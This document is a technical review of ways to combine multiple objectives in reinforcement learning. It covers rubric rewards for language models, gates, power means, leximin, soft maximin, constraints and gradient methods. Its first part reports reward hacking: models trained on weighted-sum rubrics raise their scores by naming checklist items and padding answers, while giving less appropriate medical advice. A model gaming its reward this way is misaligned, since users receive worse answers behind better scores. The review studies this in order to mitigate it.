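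For the smaller model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness ended between 24 and 29 with every seed. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The researchers retrained the smaller model, saving it at intervals, and found that most of the drop in appropriateness happened within 50 steps.

The trained model wrote about four times as much as the untrained one. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

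Two judges also compared answers blind, without a rubric. Among the pairs where each judge had a consistent preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. The decline therefore doesn't depend on the wording of the clinicians' criteria.

Another test helps explain what went wrong. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. If the two effects add, an answer that omits the key recommendation and names one more item scores about 6 points higher. As in any weighted sum, a gain on one criterion can offset a loss on another at a fixed rate, so a model gains most from whichever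 criteria are easiest to meet.

### Criteria that must hold together

To remedy this, the researchers sorted each checklist into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. A group's score is the product of its yes-or-no verdicts, so one failure makes it zero. Its weight is the total weight of its criteria, and the reward is the weighted average of the group scores.

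This changes how much a single improvement is worth. Suppose a group contains four criteria with a weight of 10 each, in a rubric with a total weight of 100. Under the plain sum, raising the probability of meeting one criterion by 0.1 always adds 0.01 to the expected reward. In the group, the gain is

(group weight / total weight) × (probability of meeting all the others) × 0.1.

If the model meets each of the other three half the time, independently, the gain is 0.4 × 0.5³ × 0.1 = 0.005. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the gain is 0.029. Meeting one criterion in isolation therefore adds much less than meeting the last one needed to complete a group.

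Within a group, the model gains most by improving on the criterion it meets least often. If the criteria are independent, the ratio between the gains from any two of them is the same as under a geometric mean of their probabilities. But if the model is bad at several criteria, all the gains become tiny, and the model may have little signal to learn from.

The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, a condition that cancels the credit whatever else the answer contains. A language model does this once, before training. For the car accident, it turned the 32 criteria into four groups:

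| Group | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Recognising an emergency | 59 |
| Possible causes | 118 |
| Expected examinations and scans | 36 |
| Clear communication | 20 |

The emergency group fails if the answer does not recommend urgent evaluation. It also fails if the answer omits advice not to eat or drink, so a lesser omission counts as much as the most serious one.

ProRubric still adds the scores of different groups together, so an answer that fails the emergency group but passes the other three gets 174/233, or 0.75. The researchers acknowledge that their method leaves fewer units that can compensate for one another, but does not eliminate compensation.

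Repeating the editing test with ProRubric gave mixed results. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test now lowered the score by 5.8 points, whereas under the sum it had not lowered it at all. Naming an item still raised the score by 2.2 points, though this could be noise. Deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 2.2 points, probably because the untrained model already failed many groups, and a failed group can't lose any more credit.

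### Changing one thing at a time

To find the cause of the decline, the researchers trained the smaller model on several variants of the reward. The figures are averages over three seeds, and the ± values show the spread across seeds.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 ± 2.2 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
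| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 ± 1.8 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 ± 1.5 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 ± 3.6 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same checklist, one overall score | 36.7 ± 0.1 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 ± 2.7 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 ± 1.8 | 35.1 | 11,500 |

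Grouping the criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. The wording of the criteria, the training judge and the learning algorithm all stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the aggregation rule was part of the problem.

The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria and gave duplicates and formatting no weight, but this did not help. If every criterion had started with the same weight, the critical ones would still have had less than 40% of the total, so most of the available reward would have come from the other criteria.

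The evidence on length is limited. Halving the length limit made answers from the model trained on the weighted sum 42% shorter, but they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The test therefore does not show how well that model would do with really short answers. In a better comparison, both trained models had the same limit of 2,048 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the ProRubric model's answer above the weighted-sum model's in 83% of the medical pairs it could decide.

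The results also do not show that strict conjunction is necessary. Partial credit within each group did as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did a single score from 1 to 10 given by a judge who read the original checklist. The larger model showed the same pattern. The researchers therefore do not claim that conjunction is the better rule. None of the successful variants scores each criterion separately and then adds up the results.

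### How well the result holds up

No reward in the table brought appropriateness back to the original model's 54.1. ProRubric came closer with an added penalty for moving away from that model. With a moderate penalty, it scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the weighted sum. This is arguably the best compromise among the reward-trained models, because it keeps most of the original appropriateness and about half of the gain in coverage. A stronger penalty brought appropriateness to 53.6, but the model then learned very little.

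Imitating example answers worked better than training on any of the rewards. The researchers fine-tuned the model on answers that were each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric. This raised appropriateness to 66.3 and matched ProRubric on coverage. Using the rubric to choose good answers apparently avoided the harm done here by training hard against it. But the fine-tuned model lost about five points on each of two multiple-choice tests, one in medicine and one in science.

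Language models assigned all the scores. On HealthBench's test of judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65, but on complex responses it was 0.45, compared with 0.57 for the average physician. Two other judges also ranked the weighted sum below the untrained model. They disagreed about the size of the drop, and one ranked ProRubric with partial credit slightly above the untrained model. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred ProRubric to the untrained model, but GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the untrained model.

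DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and judged the answers, so it could have favoured its own groups. Such bias probably explains little of the improvement, because appropriateness was 38.1 instead of 39.8 for the same seed when another model wrote the groups.

The effect also depends on the subject. The researchers trained a separate model for each of four domains and scored 200 answers per domain on four general criteria, such as putting the main request first and avoiding repetition. The table shows the change from the untrained model:

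| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The researchers have no firm explanation for the improvement in writing. In science, the criteria require work such as deriving a threshold energy, so just naming an item usually did not change the reward. A model could still increase its reward by adding correct material that nobody had requested. Grouping the science criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so the wording mattered more in science than in medicine.

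On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards thorough surveys of scientific literature, the weighted sum scored slightly higher than ProRubric (62.9 to 61.1). This fits the case for averaging exchangeable objectives, since covering one relevant method can reasonably make up for leaving out another.

### A bad sum or missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues had already reported the reversal in May 2026, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, judges given a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the original. The trained model improved mostly on criteria about completeness or whether something was present. Mahmoud and colleagues attributed the reversal to rubrics that left out important ways to fail.

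An extra experiment in the later study gives their explanation some support. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum otherwise unchanged, the appropriateness score rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it had risen from grouping the criteria. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised the score from 36.8 to 43.1.

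Both explanations therefore seem partly right, and the remedies work better together. The test favors the added criterion because it closely resembles the clinicians' criteria used to measure success. The added criterion also had a large weight, about a fifth of the total for a rubric with four groups, and the training judge applied it poorly. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that had failed this criterion, it judged 52% of the failures unwarranted.

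*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv and colleagues, June 2026) describes a more specific fault, which arises when some criteria matter only if the answer has met another one first. If an answer recommends the wrong drug but clearly explains its dose and side effects, scoring each criterion separately gives credit for explanations that are useless to the patient. Lv and colleagues prevent this with a graph that records which criteria are prerequisites for others.

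An all-or-nothing group would also remove the credit for the dose when the drug is wrong, but a wrong dose would then cancel the credit for the right drug. A prerequisite removes only the credit for the dose, which is closer to what a doctor would want here. However, someone has to annotate the relations between criteria, which ProRubric does not require.

### Gates for essential criteria

A gate is simpler because it only separates the criteria an answer must meet from the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train models that answer questions about images. Each criterion is either essential or additional and can receive partial credit. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores, but it becomes zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Additional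 criteria can therefore raise the reward only if the answer passes the gate.

Yu and colleagues rescale the scores within the group of answers to the same question before applying the gate. Suppose three answers have raw scores of (1, 0.8), (0.8, 1) and (0.9, 0.9) on two essential criteria, all above the passing threshold. Rescaling turns 0.8 into 0.5 and 0.9 into 0.75. The first two answers then have one partial score each and pass. The third has two partial scores and gets a reward of zero, even though its lowest raw score is 0.9 and the lowest for each of the others is 0.8.

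The whole method raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data, compared with training that checked only the final answer. Yu and colleagues also changed what they scored and how they checked it, so this gain does not measure the gate's contribution.

In *FACES*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model that uses the conversation and visual cues such as facial expressions to support distressed users. The reward averages three scores for how well the model understood the situation, then multiplies that average by the scores for its support strategy and its final response. An answer that scores 0.9 on each kind of understanding, 0.25 on strategy and 0.5 on the final response gets a reward of 0.11. A plain average of the five scores would be 0.69.

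The reward is the product of three factors and can never exceed the lowest of them. It ranks answers exactly as the geometric mean of the factors would, because it is the cube of that mean. This makes it closer to a power mean than the gate used by Yu and colleagues is. Ren and colleagues average the understanding scores because these are noisy and complement one another, but a complete failure to read the user's face can then go unnoticed if the other two scores are high.

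Human evaluators preferred FACES to the strongest earlier system 75.3% of the time. But FACES also introduced new scores and assigned credit to separate parts of each answer, so the preference could have several causes. Ren and colleagues compared their rule offline with a linear sum, a geometric mean and a Tchebycheff rule, which scores an answer by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. An offline test can show how each rule treats a given set of answers, but not what a model would learn if trained with that rule.

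### Power means applied directly

The rubric studies test all-or-nothing groups and gates, so they support power means only indirectly. With yes-or-no verdicts, every power mean with an exponent of zero or below gives the same score as an all-or-nothing group, so testing the choice of exponent requires graded scores.

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, combined graded scores from reward models using a weighted power mean whose exponent p is at most 1, and looked for a way to optimise it with little computation. For a weighted sum, a developer can train one model per objective and multiply the models' probabilities for each possible answer, with the weights as exponents, so new weights need no new training. This method does not work for other power means.

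The method turns the problem into a series of weighted sums. The developer chooses a target for the power mean, which defines a set of acceptable score combinations. In each round, the algorithm estimates the current average score on every objective and finds the nearest acceptable combination. The direction towards that combination sets the weights for the next round, so objectives that fall further short of it get more weight. The algorithm optimises the scalarised expected return, meaning the power mean of the average scores, so good answers can still hide a few terrible ones within an objective's average.

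Xiong and Singh tested this on Llama 2 7B, with reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. At p = 0.5, they compared their method with two weighted-sum methods on two pairs of objectives, using five sets of weights for each pair. Their method came closest to the acceptable set in nine of the ten cases. For harmlessness and humour, three of the five differences between it and the better weighted-sum method were tiny.

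Training directly on the power mean did worst in nine of the ten cases. The reward models can give negative scores, for which the power mean is not defined, so Xiong and Singh replaced those scores with zero. They suspect this stalled training, because a small improvement in a negative score then had no effect on the reward.

These distances are weak evidence of how well a model did on its worst objective. Because the rewards can exceed 1, even a model that reached the target could have failed one objective completely. For example, with equal weights, p = 0.5 and a target of 0.5, scores of 2 and 0 are acceptable, since ((√2 + 0)/2)² = 0.5.

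Xiong and Singh report the separate scores for the strictest exponent, minus infinity, where the power mean is the minimum. They compared their method with max-min RLHF, an earlier method that also tries to raise the lowest score:

| Objectives | Xiong and Singh | Max-min RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless, helpful | 0.034, 0.497 | −0.135, 0.393 |
| Harmless, humorous | 1.097, 1.297 | 1.530, 1.146 |

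The lowest score rose in the first pair and fell slightly in the second, from 1.146 to 1.097. Xiong and Singh call their results better overall, but on their own measure each method had the better result in one pair. Neither method used an arithmetic mean, so the comparison does not show whether a strict power mean protects the worst objective better than an average.

Gao and colleagues made that comparison in their drug-design experiment, and the geometric mean did better. They then improved the individual scores by passing each property through a sigmoid that gives 0.5 at the target.

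Suppose two properties need improvement, and the curve's steepness is 5 divided by the improvement required. A molecule that just reaches both targets scores 0.5 on each. Another molecule improves one property by twice the required amount, which scores 0.993, and leaves the other unchanged, which scores 0.007. The arithmetic mean is 0.5 for both molecules, but the geometric mean is 0.5 for the first and 0.08 for the second.

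With these scores, the success rate under the geometric mean rose from 39.7% to 48.9%. On combinations of properties that were absent from the training data, it was 39.5%, compared with 24.4% before reinforcement learning. A smoothed minimum did almost as well, with 47.0% on the familiar combinations. Gao and colleagues applied it to advantages, which a power mean cannot combine. For advantages a₁ to aₙ, the formula is

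−ln(e^(−a₁) + … + e^(−aₙ)).

It gives 0.31 for two advantages of 1 and −0.13 for advantages of 2 and 0, although both pairs have the same sum.

A molecule succeeds only if every property passes, so the higher rate means that more molecules had no failing property. This is the most direct sign in these studies that a power mean helped objectives sacrificed under an average. Plots for one task with five properties also show all five staying within their safe ranges under the geometric mean and the smoothed minimum, but not under the arithmetic mean. The success rate does not measure how badly the worst property did in the molecules that failed, which were still just over half of the total in the best run. The property values also came from software predictions, not laboratory tests.

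## Other safeguards and the price of strictness

In the drug-design experiment, a smoothed minimum did almost as well as a geometric mean, so power means are not the only way to protect the worst objective. Some alternatives give stronger guarantees than a power mean, and each requires the designer to know something different. The strict ones also have drawbacks, which most of the experiments so far were not designed to measure.

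### The minimum and leximin

If the combined score is the lowest individual score, a combined score of 0.9 guarantees at least 0.9 on every objective. No power mean with a finite exponent gives as strong a guarantee. The designer still needs to put the objectives on a common scale, but doesn't need to choose weights or an exponent.

The drawback of the minimum is that it depends only on the worst objective, so a robot with scores of (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) ties with one that has (0.3, 0.9, 0.9). *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) notes that maximising the lowest score often gives inefficient results overall.

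Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on, so it prefers the second robot. For any two systems with positive scores, a power mean with a sufficiently negative exponent ranks them as leximin does. But leximin ranks (0.31, 0.31, 0.31) above (0.30, 0.90, 0.90), even though the difference of 0.01 may be smaller than the measurement error. No single combined score can reproduce leximin's ranking exactly, so a training algorithm would have to compare whole lists of scores.

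Smith and colleagues use "leximin" in a second sense, for an order of objectives that the designer fixes in advance, such as safety first and speed second. Most authors call that a lexicographic order.

### Generalised Gini weights

The generalised Gini rule sorts the scores from lowest to highest and then takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the lowest score:

G = w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎

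Here x₍₁₎ is the lowest score, and the weights decrease from the lowest score to the highest and add up to 1. With five objectives and weights of 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15, system A (four scores of 0.95 and one of 0.05) gets 0.65, and system B (0.70 on everything) gets 0.70.

For a given combined score y, the worst score is lowest when all the others are 1. The worst score is therefore at least 1 − (1 − y)/w₁, or 0 if that is negative. At a combined score of 0.9, these weights guarantee 0.70 on each of the five objectives, compared with 0.64 for the harmonic mean and 0.50 for the arithmetic mean. At 0.65, they guarantee nothing, while the harmonic mean guarantees 0.27.

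The Gini rule loses the guarantee because its weights depend on the order of the scores, not their size. In system A, a small improvement in avoiding people counts five times as much as the same improvement in speed, and this would still be true if the score on avoiding people fell from 0.05 to 0.001. But the Gini rule works with zero and negative scores, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change how it ranks systems.

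The rule is equivalent to assigning the weights to the objectives in every possible order and taking the lowest weighted sum. Siddique and colleagues illustrate this with weights of 2 and 1, which they don't rescale to add up to 1. Scores of (3, 1) give 7 or 5, so the rule returns 5. Scores of (2, 3) give 7 or 8, so it returns 7, and the second pair ranks higher.

They use this form to prove that some ordinary weighted sum would also select the best policy under a Gini rule. This holds if policies can choose at random, but it can fail otherwise. The earlier reckless, timid and balanced robots have (speed, safety) scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). With Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the reckless and timid robots each get 0.2 and the balanced robot gets 0.45, so the Gini rule selects the balanced robot, although no weighted sum does. If the operator can toss a coin to choose between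 the reckless and timid robots, the toss gets 0.5 and beats the balanced robot.

Siddique and colleagues trained policies with Gini weights on three simulated tasks: conserving sea otters and the abalone they eat, gathering resources, and choosing adverts for seven products. Their policies had the highest Gini scores on all three, which is unsurprising because the rival methods did not use that rule in training. Comparing their simplest method with Envelope is more useful, because the two differ only in that Envelope uses a weighted sum in place of the Gini rule. They measured how much of the range of possible outcomes each set of policies covered. Coverage was 2.22 with the Gini rule and 2.35 without it on the first task, 16.92 and 17.51 on the second, and 10.45 and 10.55 on the third. These differences are all smaller than the variation between runs, so the extra protection apparently reduced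 coverage little on these tasks.

### Soft maximin

A strict minimum can stop a system with many objectives from acting. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, describes a hypothetical system with dozens of objectives that compares each action with doing nothing. Nearly every action would make at least one objective slightly worse, so the system would usually do nothing.

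Harmless actions become rarer as the number of objectives grows. Suppose the system has ten possible actions, and each has an independent 5% chance of harming each objective. With ten objectives, at least one action is almost certain to be harmless, but with 100, there is a 94% chance that every action harms at least one objective.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas proposed "soft maximin" rules as a compromise between the minimum and a plain sum. Their preferred rule transforms each score x and adds up the results:

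- f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above zero
- f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) if x is zero or below

Starting from zero on two objectives, a gain of 4.6 on one offsets a loss of 1 on the other. A loss of 2 requires a gain of about 594, and a loss of 3 requires a gain of more than 190 million. A stricter version uses 1 − e^(−x) for gains too, so no gain can contribute more than 1. With two objectives, no gain on one can then offset a loss greater than ln 2, or about 0.69, on the other.

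This stricter version ranks options exactly as the smoothed minimum in the drug-design experiment does. Adding the same constant to every score leaves its ranking unchanged, but multiplying every score by 10 makes it much stricter. With power means, multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged, but adding a constant can change it. A designer who is unsure of the zero point but confident about the units may therefore prefer the exponential rule.

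In 2022, Smith and colleagues compared their preferred rule with a thresholded method that first brings a safety objective up to a required level and only then improves performance. The agents learned four small tasks on a grid. In two, the agent carried bottles that it might drop, and in one of those the dropped bottles broke. In the third, it could take a short cut through doors but had to close them behind it. In the fourth, Sokoban, it had to push a box out of the way without trapping the box in a corner.

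The table shows average scores during 5,000 episodes of training, over 100 runs. The score combines success at the task with penalties for side effects.

| Task | Soft maximin | Threshold | Plain sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |

Soft maximin had a clear advantage with breakable bottles but did much worse than the thresholded method in Sokoban. After training, the best of the new rules and the thresholded method performed about equally well, so the main benefit of the new rules was fewer mistakes during training, which still matters for a robot that has to learn among people.

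Soft maximin failed in Sokoban largely because of the scale of the safety scores. When Smith and colleagues multiplied those scores by 10, its result rose from −10.29 to 10.92, slightly ahead of the threshold method. But the same change lowered its result in the breakable bottles task from 6.54 to 4.44, and multiplying by 100 lowered it to −3.49. Soft maximin has no threshold to tune, but the designer still has to choose the units well.

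In a later test, agents had to collect food, water and gold. Under the stricter exponential rule, gains beyond a certain point add almost nothing to the score. An agent using that rule spent only 40 of the last 5,000 steps on gold, even after the reward for gold had risen sixteenfold. An agent using the logarithm for gains spent 258 steps on gold and ended up with only slightly less food and water.

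### Thresholds and constraints

With a threshold, a designer can require a safety score of at least 0.80 and then pick the fastest robot that qualifies, whereas a power mean only penalizes a shortfall. A robot with a speed of 0.95 and a safety score of 0.79 has a harmonic mean of 0.86, compared with 0.62 for a robot with a speed of 0.50 and a safety score of 0.80, even though only the second meets the requirement. This is a serious objection to the power mean if 0.80 is a real limit, such as a legal minimum distance from pedestrians, but much less serious if somebody chose 0.80 because it was a round number.

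Thresholds usually come with a lexicographic order. In the thresholded method, the agent compares actions on safety first, but counts every safety score above the threshold as equal to the threshold. The agent therefore has no reason to raise safety from 0.80 to 0.90, even if doing so wouldn't reduce speed.

Vamplew and co-workers, who developed the thresholded method used in the bottle tests, found that a hard threshold can also make agents sometimes stop taking useful actions during training. An agent makes random moves while it explores, so every route that finishes the task may carry too much risk of dropping a bottle. Staying put then looks best, because performance counts only once the safety requirement is met. The agent may recover later, when it explores less.

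Smith and colleagues tested whether abrupt steps slow learning by rounding the scores before applying soft maximin. With breakable bottles, rounding the safety score to the nearest 100 cut the result from about 6.6 to 1.4. Rounding the performance score the same way cut it to −40, because the agent could no longer detect any reward for delivering a bottle. A well-placed threshold does much less damage, but the designer has to know where to place it.

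Constrained training turns the requirement into a weight that the algorithm adjusts. To maximise speed while keeping safety at or above a level c, the algorithm maximises

speed + λ × (safety − c)

and raises λ when safety is below c or lowers it when safety is above c. This is a weighted sum, but the designer chooses the required level and the algorithm finds the weight.

The earlier robot starts at 0.5 on both objectives and loses 0.08 in safety for every 0.1 it gains in speed. If c is 0.4, the fastest permitted robot has a speed of 0.625. The right value of λ is 1.25, at which each gain in speed exactly offsets the loss in safety, so every speed gives the same total. If λ is slightly lower, the algorithm moves toward full speed and a safety score of 0.1. Training can therefore swing between unsafe and overcautious policies instead of settling at the limit. If no policy can reach c, λ keeps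 rising and speed counts for less and less.

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies constrained training to language models. It uses human judgements to train one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. Training then maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. Because the limit applies to an average, many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones.

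### Gates in driving scores

A gate also involves a threshold, but it acts by multiplication. NAVSIM, a benchmark for self-driving software, is a good example. In its original version, from 2024, the score for a short drive is

no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × safe distance + 2 × comfort)/12

where each term lies between 0 and 1. If the car causes a collision with another road user or leaves the drivable area, one of the first two terms is zero and so is the score. A later version adds gates for driving in the wrong direction and for ignoring traffic lights.

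Suppose a car avoids both failures, keeps a safe distance, drives comfortably and makes 60% of the possible progress. It scores (5 + 2 + 3)/12, or 0.83. If it had left the road, it would have scored 0. Another car makes full progress but comes dangerously close to the vehicle in front, so it scores 0 for safe distance and 7/12, or 0.58, overall. A car that keeps its distance but makes no progress gets the same score.

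A gate stops high scores on other objectives from making up for the failures it covers, but it still lets them make up for everything else, including near misses. It also treats a minor scrape the same as a fatal crash if both trigger it. Gates in rubrics for language models have the same limits.

The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What it guarantees | What the designer must know | How it can fail |
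| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power mean with a negative exponent | A minimum on every objective that rises with the combined score | A common scale with a meaningful zero, and an exponent | It may accept a shortfall in return for other gains |
| Minimum or leximin | The combined or lowest score on every objective | A common scale | It gives little or no credit for other objectives |
| Generalised Gini | A minimum, but only at high combined scores | A common scale and a weight for each rank | It doesn't become stricter as the worst score falls |
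| Soft maximin | Large losses are very hard or impossible to offset | The zero point and the units | It is too lenient or too strict if the units are wrong |
| Threshold or constraint | The required level, if training reaches it | A level that is both sufficient and attainable | The agent may stall, or stop improving at the threshold |
| Gate | A score above zero means the failure did not occur | Which failures are unacceptable | It ignores near misses |

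### Combining gradients

Another group of methods keeps the scores separate and combines the objectives' gradients into each training step. A neural network is trained in many small steps, each of which changes its parameters slightly, and an objective's gradient is the direction of change that improves that objective fastest.

*A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) shows that several of these methods can be described using power means. Each method in effect estimates how much a proposed step would improve each objective, then chooses the direction with the highest power mean of those improvements. The methods differ in the exponent they use.

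Here is what this implies when a step of length 1 can improve speed by up to 1 or safety by up to 0.1, and the two gradients are at right angles:

| Exponent | Method | Improvement in speed | Improvement in safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Average of the gradients | 0.995 | 0.010 |
| 0 | Nash-MTL | 0.707 | 0.071 |
| −1 | FairGrad | 0.421 | 0.091 |
| −∞ | MGDA | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Moving from the average to the geometric mean makes safety improve seven times as fast and gives up less than a third of the improvement in speed. Lowering the exponent from −1 to minus infinity gives up three-quarters of the remaining improvement in speed and adds less than 0.01 to safety. At least in this example, most of the benefit of strictness comes early, before most of the loss in speed.

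These methods apply power means to each objective's improvement rather than its score. They treat an objective at 0.05 the same as one at 0.95 if both can improve equally fast, so they don't guarantee a minimum score. Hu and colleagues prove that the methods approach a point where no small change would improve every objective at once. This guarantee is weak because a very fast and very dangerous robot could be at such a point.

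*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. It keeps Safe RLHF's separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness but sets no limit on harm. When the two gradients broadly agree, the method reduces the influence of the larger one. For example, it moves a 9:1 ratio of gradient lengths towards 3:1, and gets closer to 3:1 the more the gradients agree. When the gradients conflict, it removes the opposing parts, as PCGrad does. If one objective has priority, the method leaves that objective's gradient intact and changes only the other, which applies a kind of lexicographic order at each step.

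Fang and colleagues report average scores of 5.59 for helpfulness and 6.90 for harmlessness over three sets of prompts, compared with 5.17 and 6.44 for GDPO, which normalises each reward before adding them. Both objectives improved, with no trade-off between them. However, the scores came from learned models, apparently the same ones that supplied the rewards in training.

They also trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly and briefly, giving priority to correctness. Average accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 59.3% for GDPO, but the answers were nearly twice as long (2,554 tokens against 1,392). This trade-off is expected when correctness has priority, but a user who pays by the token might prefer GDPO.

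### What strictness costs

The clearest drawback of strictness is lower performance on the other objectives, and a stricter method does not always protect better. Hu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's incomes, with one objective for accuracy and two for reducing differences in error rates between groups. MGDA, the strictest method, reached 75.7% accuracy, with differences of 61.0 and 7.6 percentage points. A method that starts from a fixed combination of gradients and only removes conflicts did better on all three objectives, with 79.0% accuracy and differences of 54.0 and 6.2 points. Hu and colleagues did not intend these tests as a ranking, but they note that MGDA can stall at poor solutions.

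An objective that cannot be improved causes a different problem. Suppose the delivery robot works in such a crowded street that no policy can score above 0.1 on avoiding people. The combined score of five objectives then depends on the other four like this:

| Rule | Others at 0.5 | Others at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Geometric mean | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.28 | 0.36 |
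| Power mean, p = −2 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under the minimum, the robot has no reason to improve anything else. Under p = −2 it has very little.

The strict rules also allow a large loss in one objective for the last bit of another's progress towards the limit. Suppose the robot scores 0.09 on avoiding people and can reach 0.10 by giving up some speed, currently 0.90. The arithmetic mean would let speed fall to 0.89, the geometric mean to 0.81, the harmonic mean to 0.45, and p = −2 to 0.20. A designer might accept that large a loss to prevent injuries, but probably not if the score is low because the sensor is badly calibrated.

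Rescaling the objective so that 0.1 counts as 1 would remove the distortion, but it would also give a robot that keeps bumping into people a perfect score for avoiding them. A constraint requiring a level of 0.8 wouldn't work either, because the robot can't reach it. In such a case the useful conclusion may be that the robot shouldn't work in that street, and we can't get that conclusion from any aggregation rule.

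The third drawback of strictness is sensitivity to noise. Suppose two systems each have twenty objectives, measured with normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 0.1. The first system has a true score of 0.70 on every objective. The second has 0.95 on nineteen and 0.55 on the last. Ranking by the minimum should favor the first system, but its lowest measured score averages about 0.51, because at least one of its twenty scores is nearly always measured well below 0.70. The second system's lowest measured score averages about 0.55. The minimum would therefore pick the second system more often than not, even though its worst objective has the lower true score.

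Hu and colleagues provide related evidence, though they tested a deliberate attack rather than random noise. Ten participants jointly trained an image classifier, each with its own data, while an attacker submitted a gradient pointing opposite to one participant's. MGDA gave each of the two opposing gradients a weight of nearly one half, so they almost cancelled and the classifier learned very little. Capping the weight of any single gradient gave the participants much higher accuracy. Without an attacker, the capped and uncapped versions performed about equally well. With the cap, however, a step may now make some objectives worse.

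Finally, strict rules can leave a learning algorithm with almost nothing to learn from. Suppose a language model gets credit only for answers that meet all ten criteria, and it meets each criterion 30% of the time, independently. About one answer in 170,000 earns credit. An algorithm that compares eight answers to each question will almost always get eight scores of zero, while a plain sum would usually identify the best answer. One option is to start with a lenient rule and tighten it later, as the tokamak researchers did with their position score.

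### A small set of policies for many exponents

A designer who doesn't know how strict to be can compute a set of policies, which Kim and colleagues call a portfolio, and choose among them later. They write α for the required share of the best attainable power mean. In the earlier example, α was 60%.

Their method starts from a very strict exponent, where the best policy is also good enough for every stricter exponent. It then searches for a higher exponent up to which this policy is still good enough, finds the best policy there, and repeats until the exponent reaches 1. The search can skip the exponents in between because power means never fall as the exponent rises. If a policy's mean at one exponent is at least α times the best attainable mean at a higher exponent, the policy is good enough at every exponent between them.

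This also limits the size of the portfolio. The best attainable mean has to rise by some minimum factor before the method needs another policy, and it can't exceed the highest possible reward. The number of policies is therefore at most proportional to ln κ/ln(1/α), where κ is the highest possible reward divided by the lowest. If κ is 100, this ratio is about 9 for α = 0.6 and 44 for α = 0.9. The ratio does not depend on the number of objectives.

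Kim and colleagues needed far fewer policies in practice. The table shows how close the portfolio came to the best attainable mean at the exponent where it did worst:

| Setting | One policy | Two | Three | Largest portfolio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aid after a natural disaster, 12 groups | 0.706 | 0.904 | 0.937 | 1.000 (five) |
| Calls from health workers | 0.924 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 1.000 (seven) |
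| Taxi with four routes | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.99 (ten) |

In the health programme, a single policy was within 8% of the best at every exponent, so there was little reason to argue about the exact exponent. In the disaster setting, one policy could fall almost 30% short of the best, and adding a second removed most of that gap. Choosing exponents at random there did nearly as well as the systematic method with two policies (0.890), but with four it scored 0.888 while the systematic method reached 0.998.

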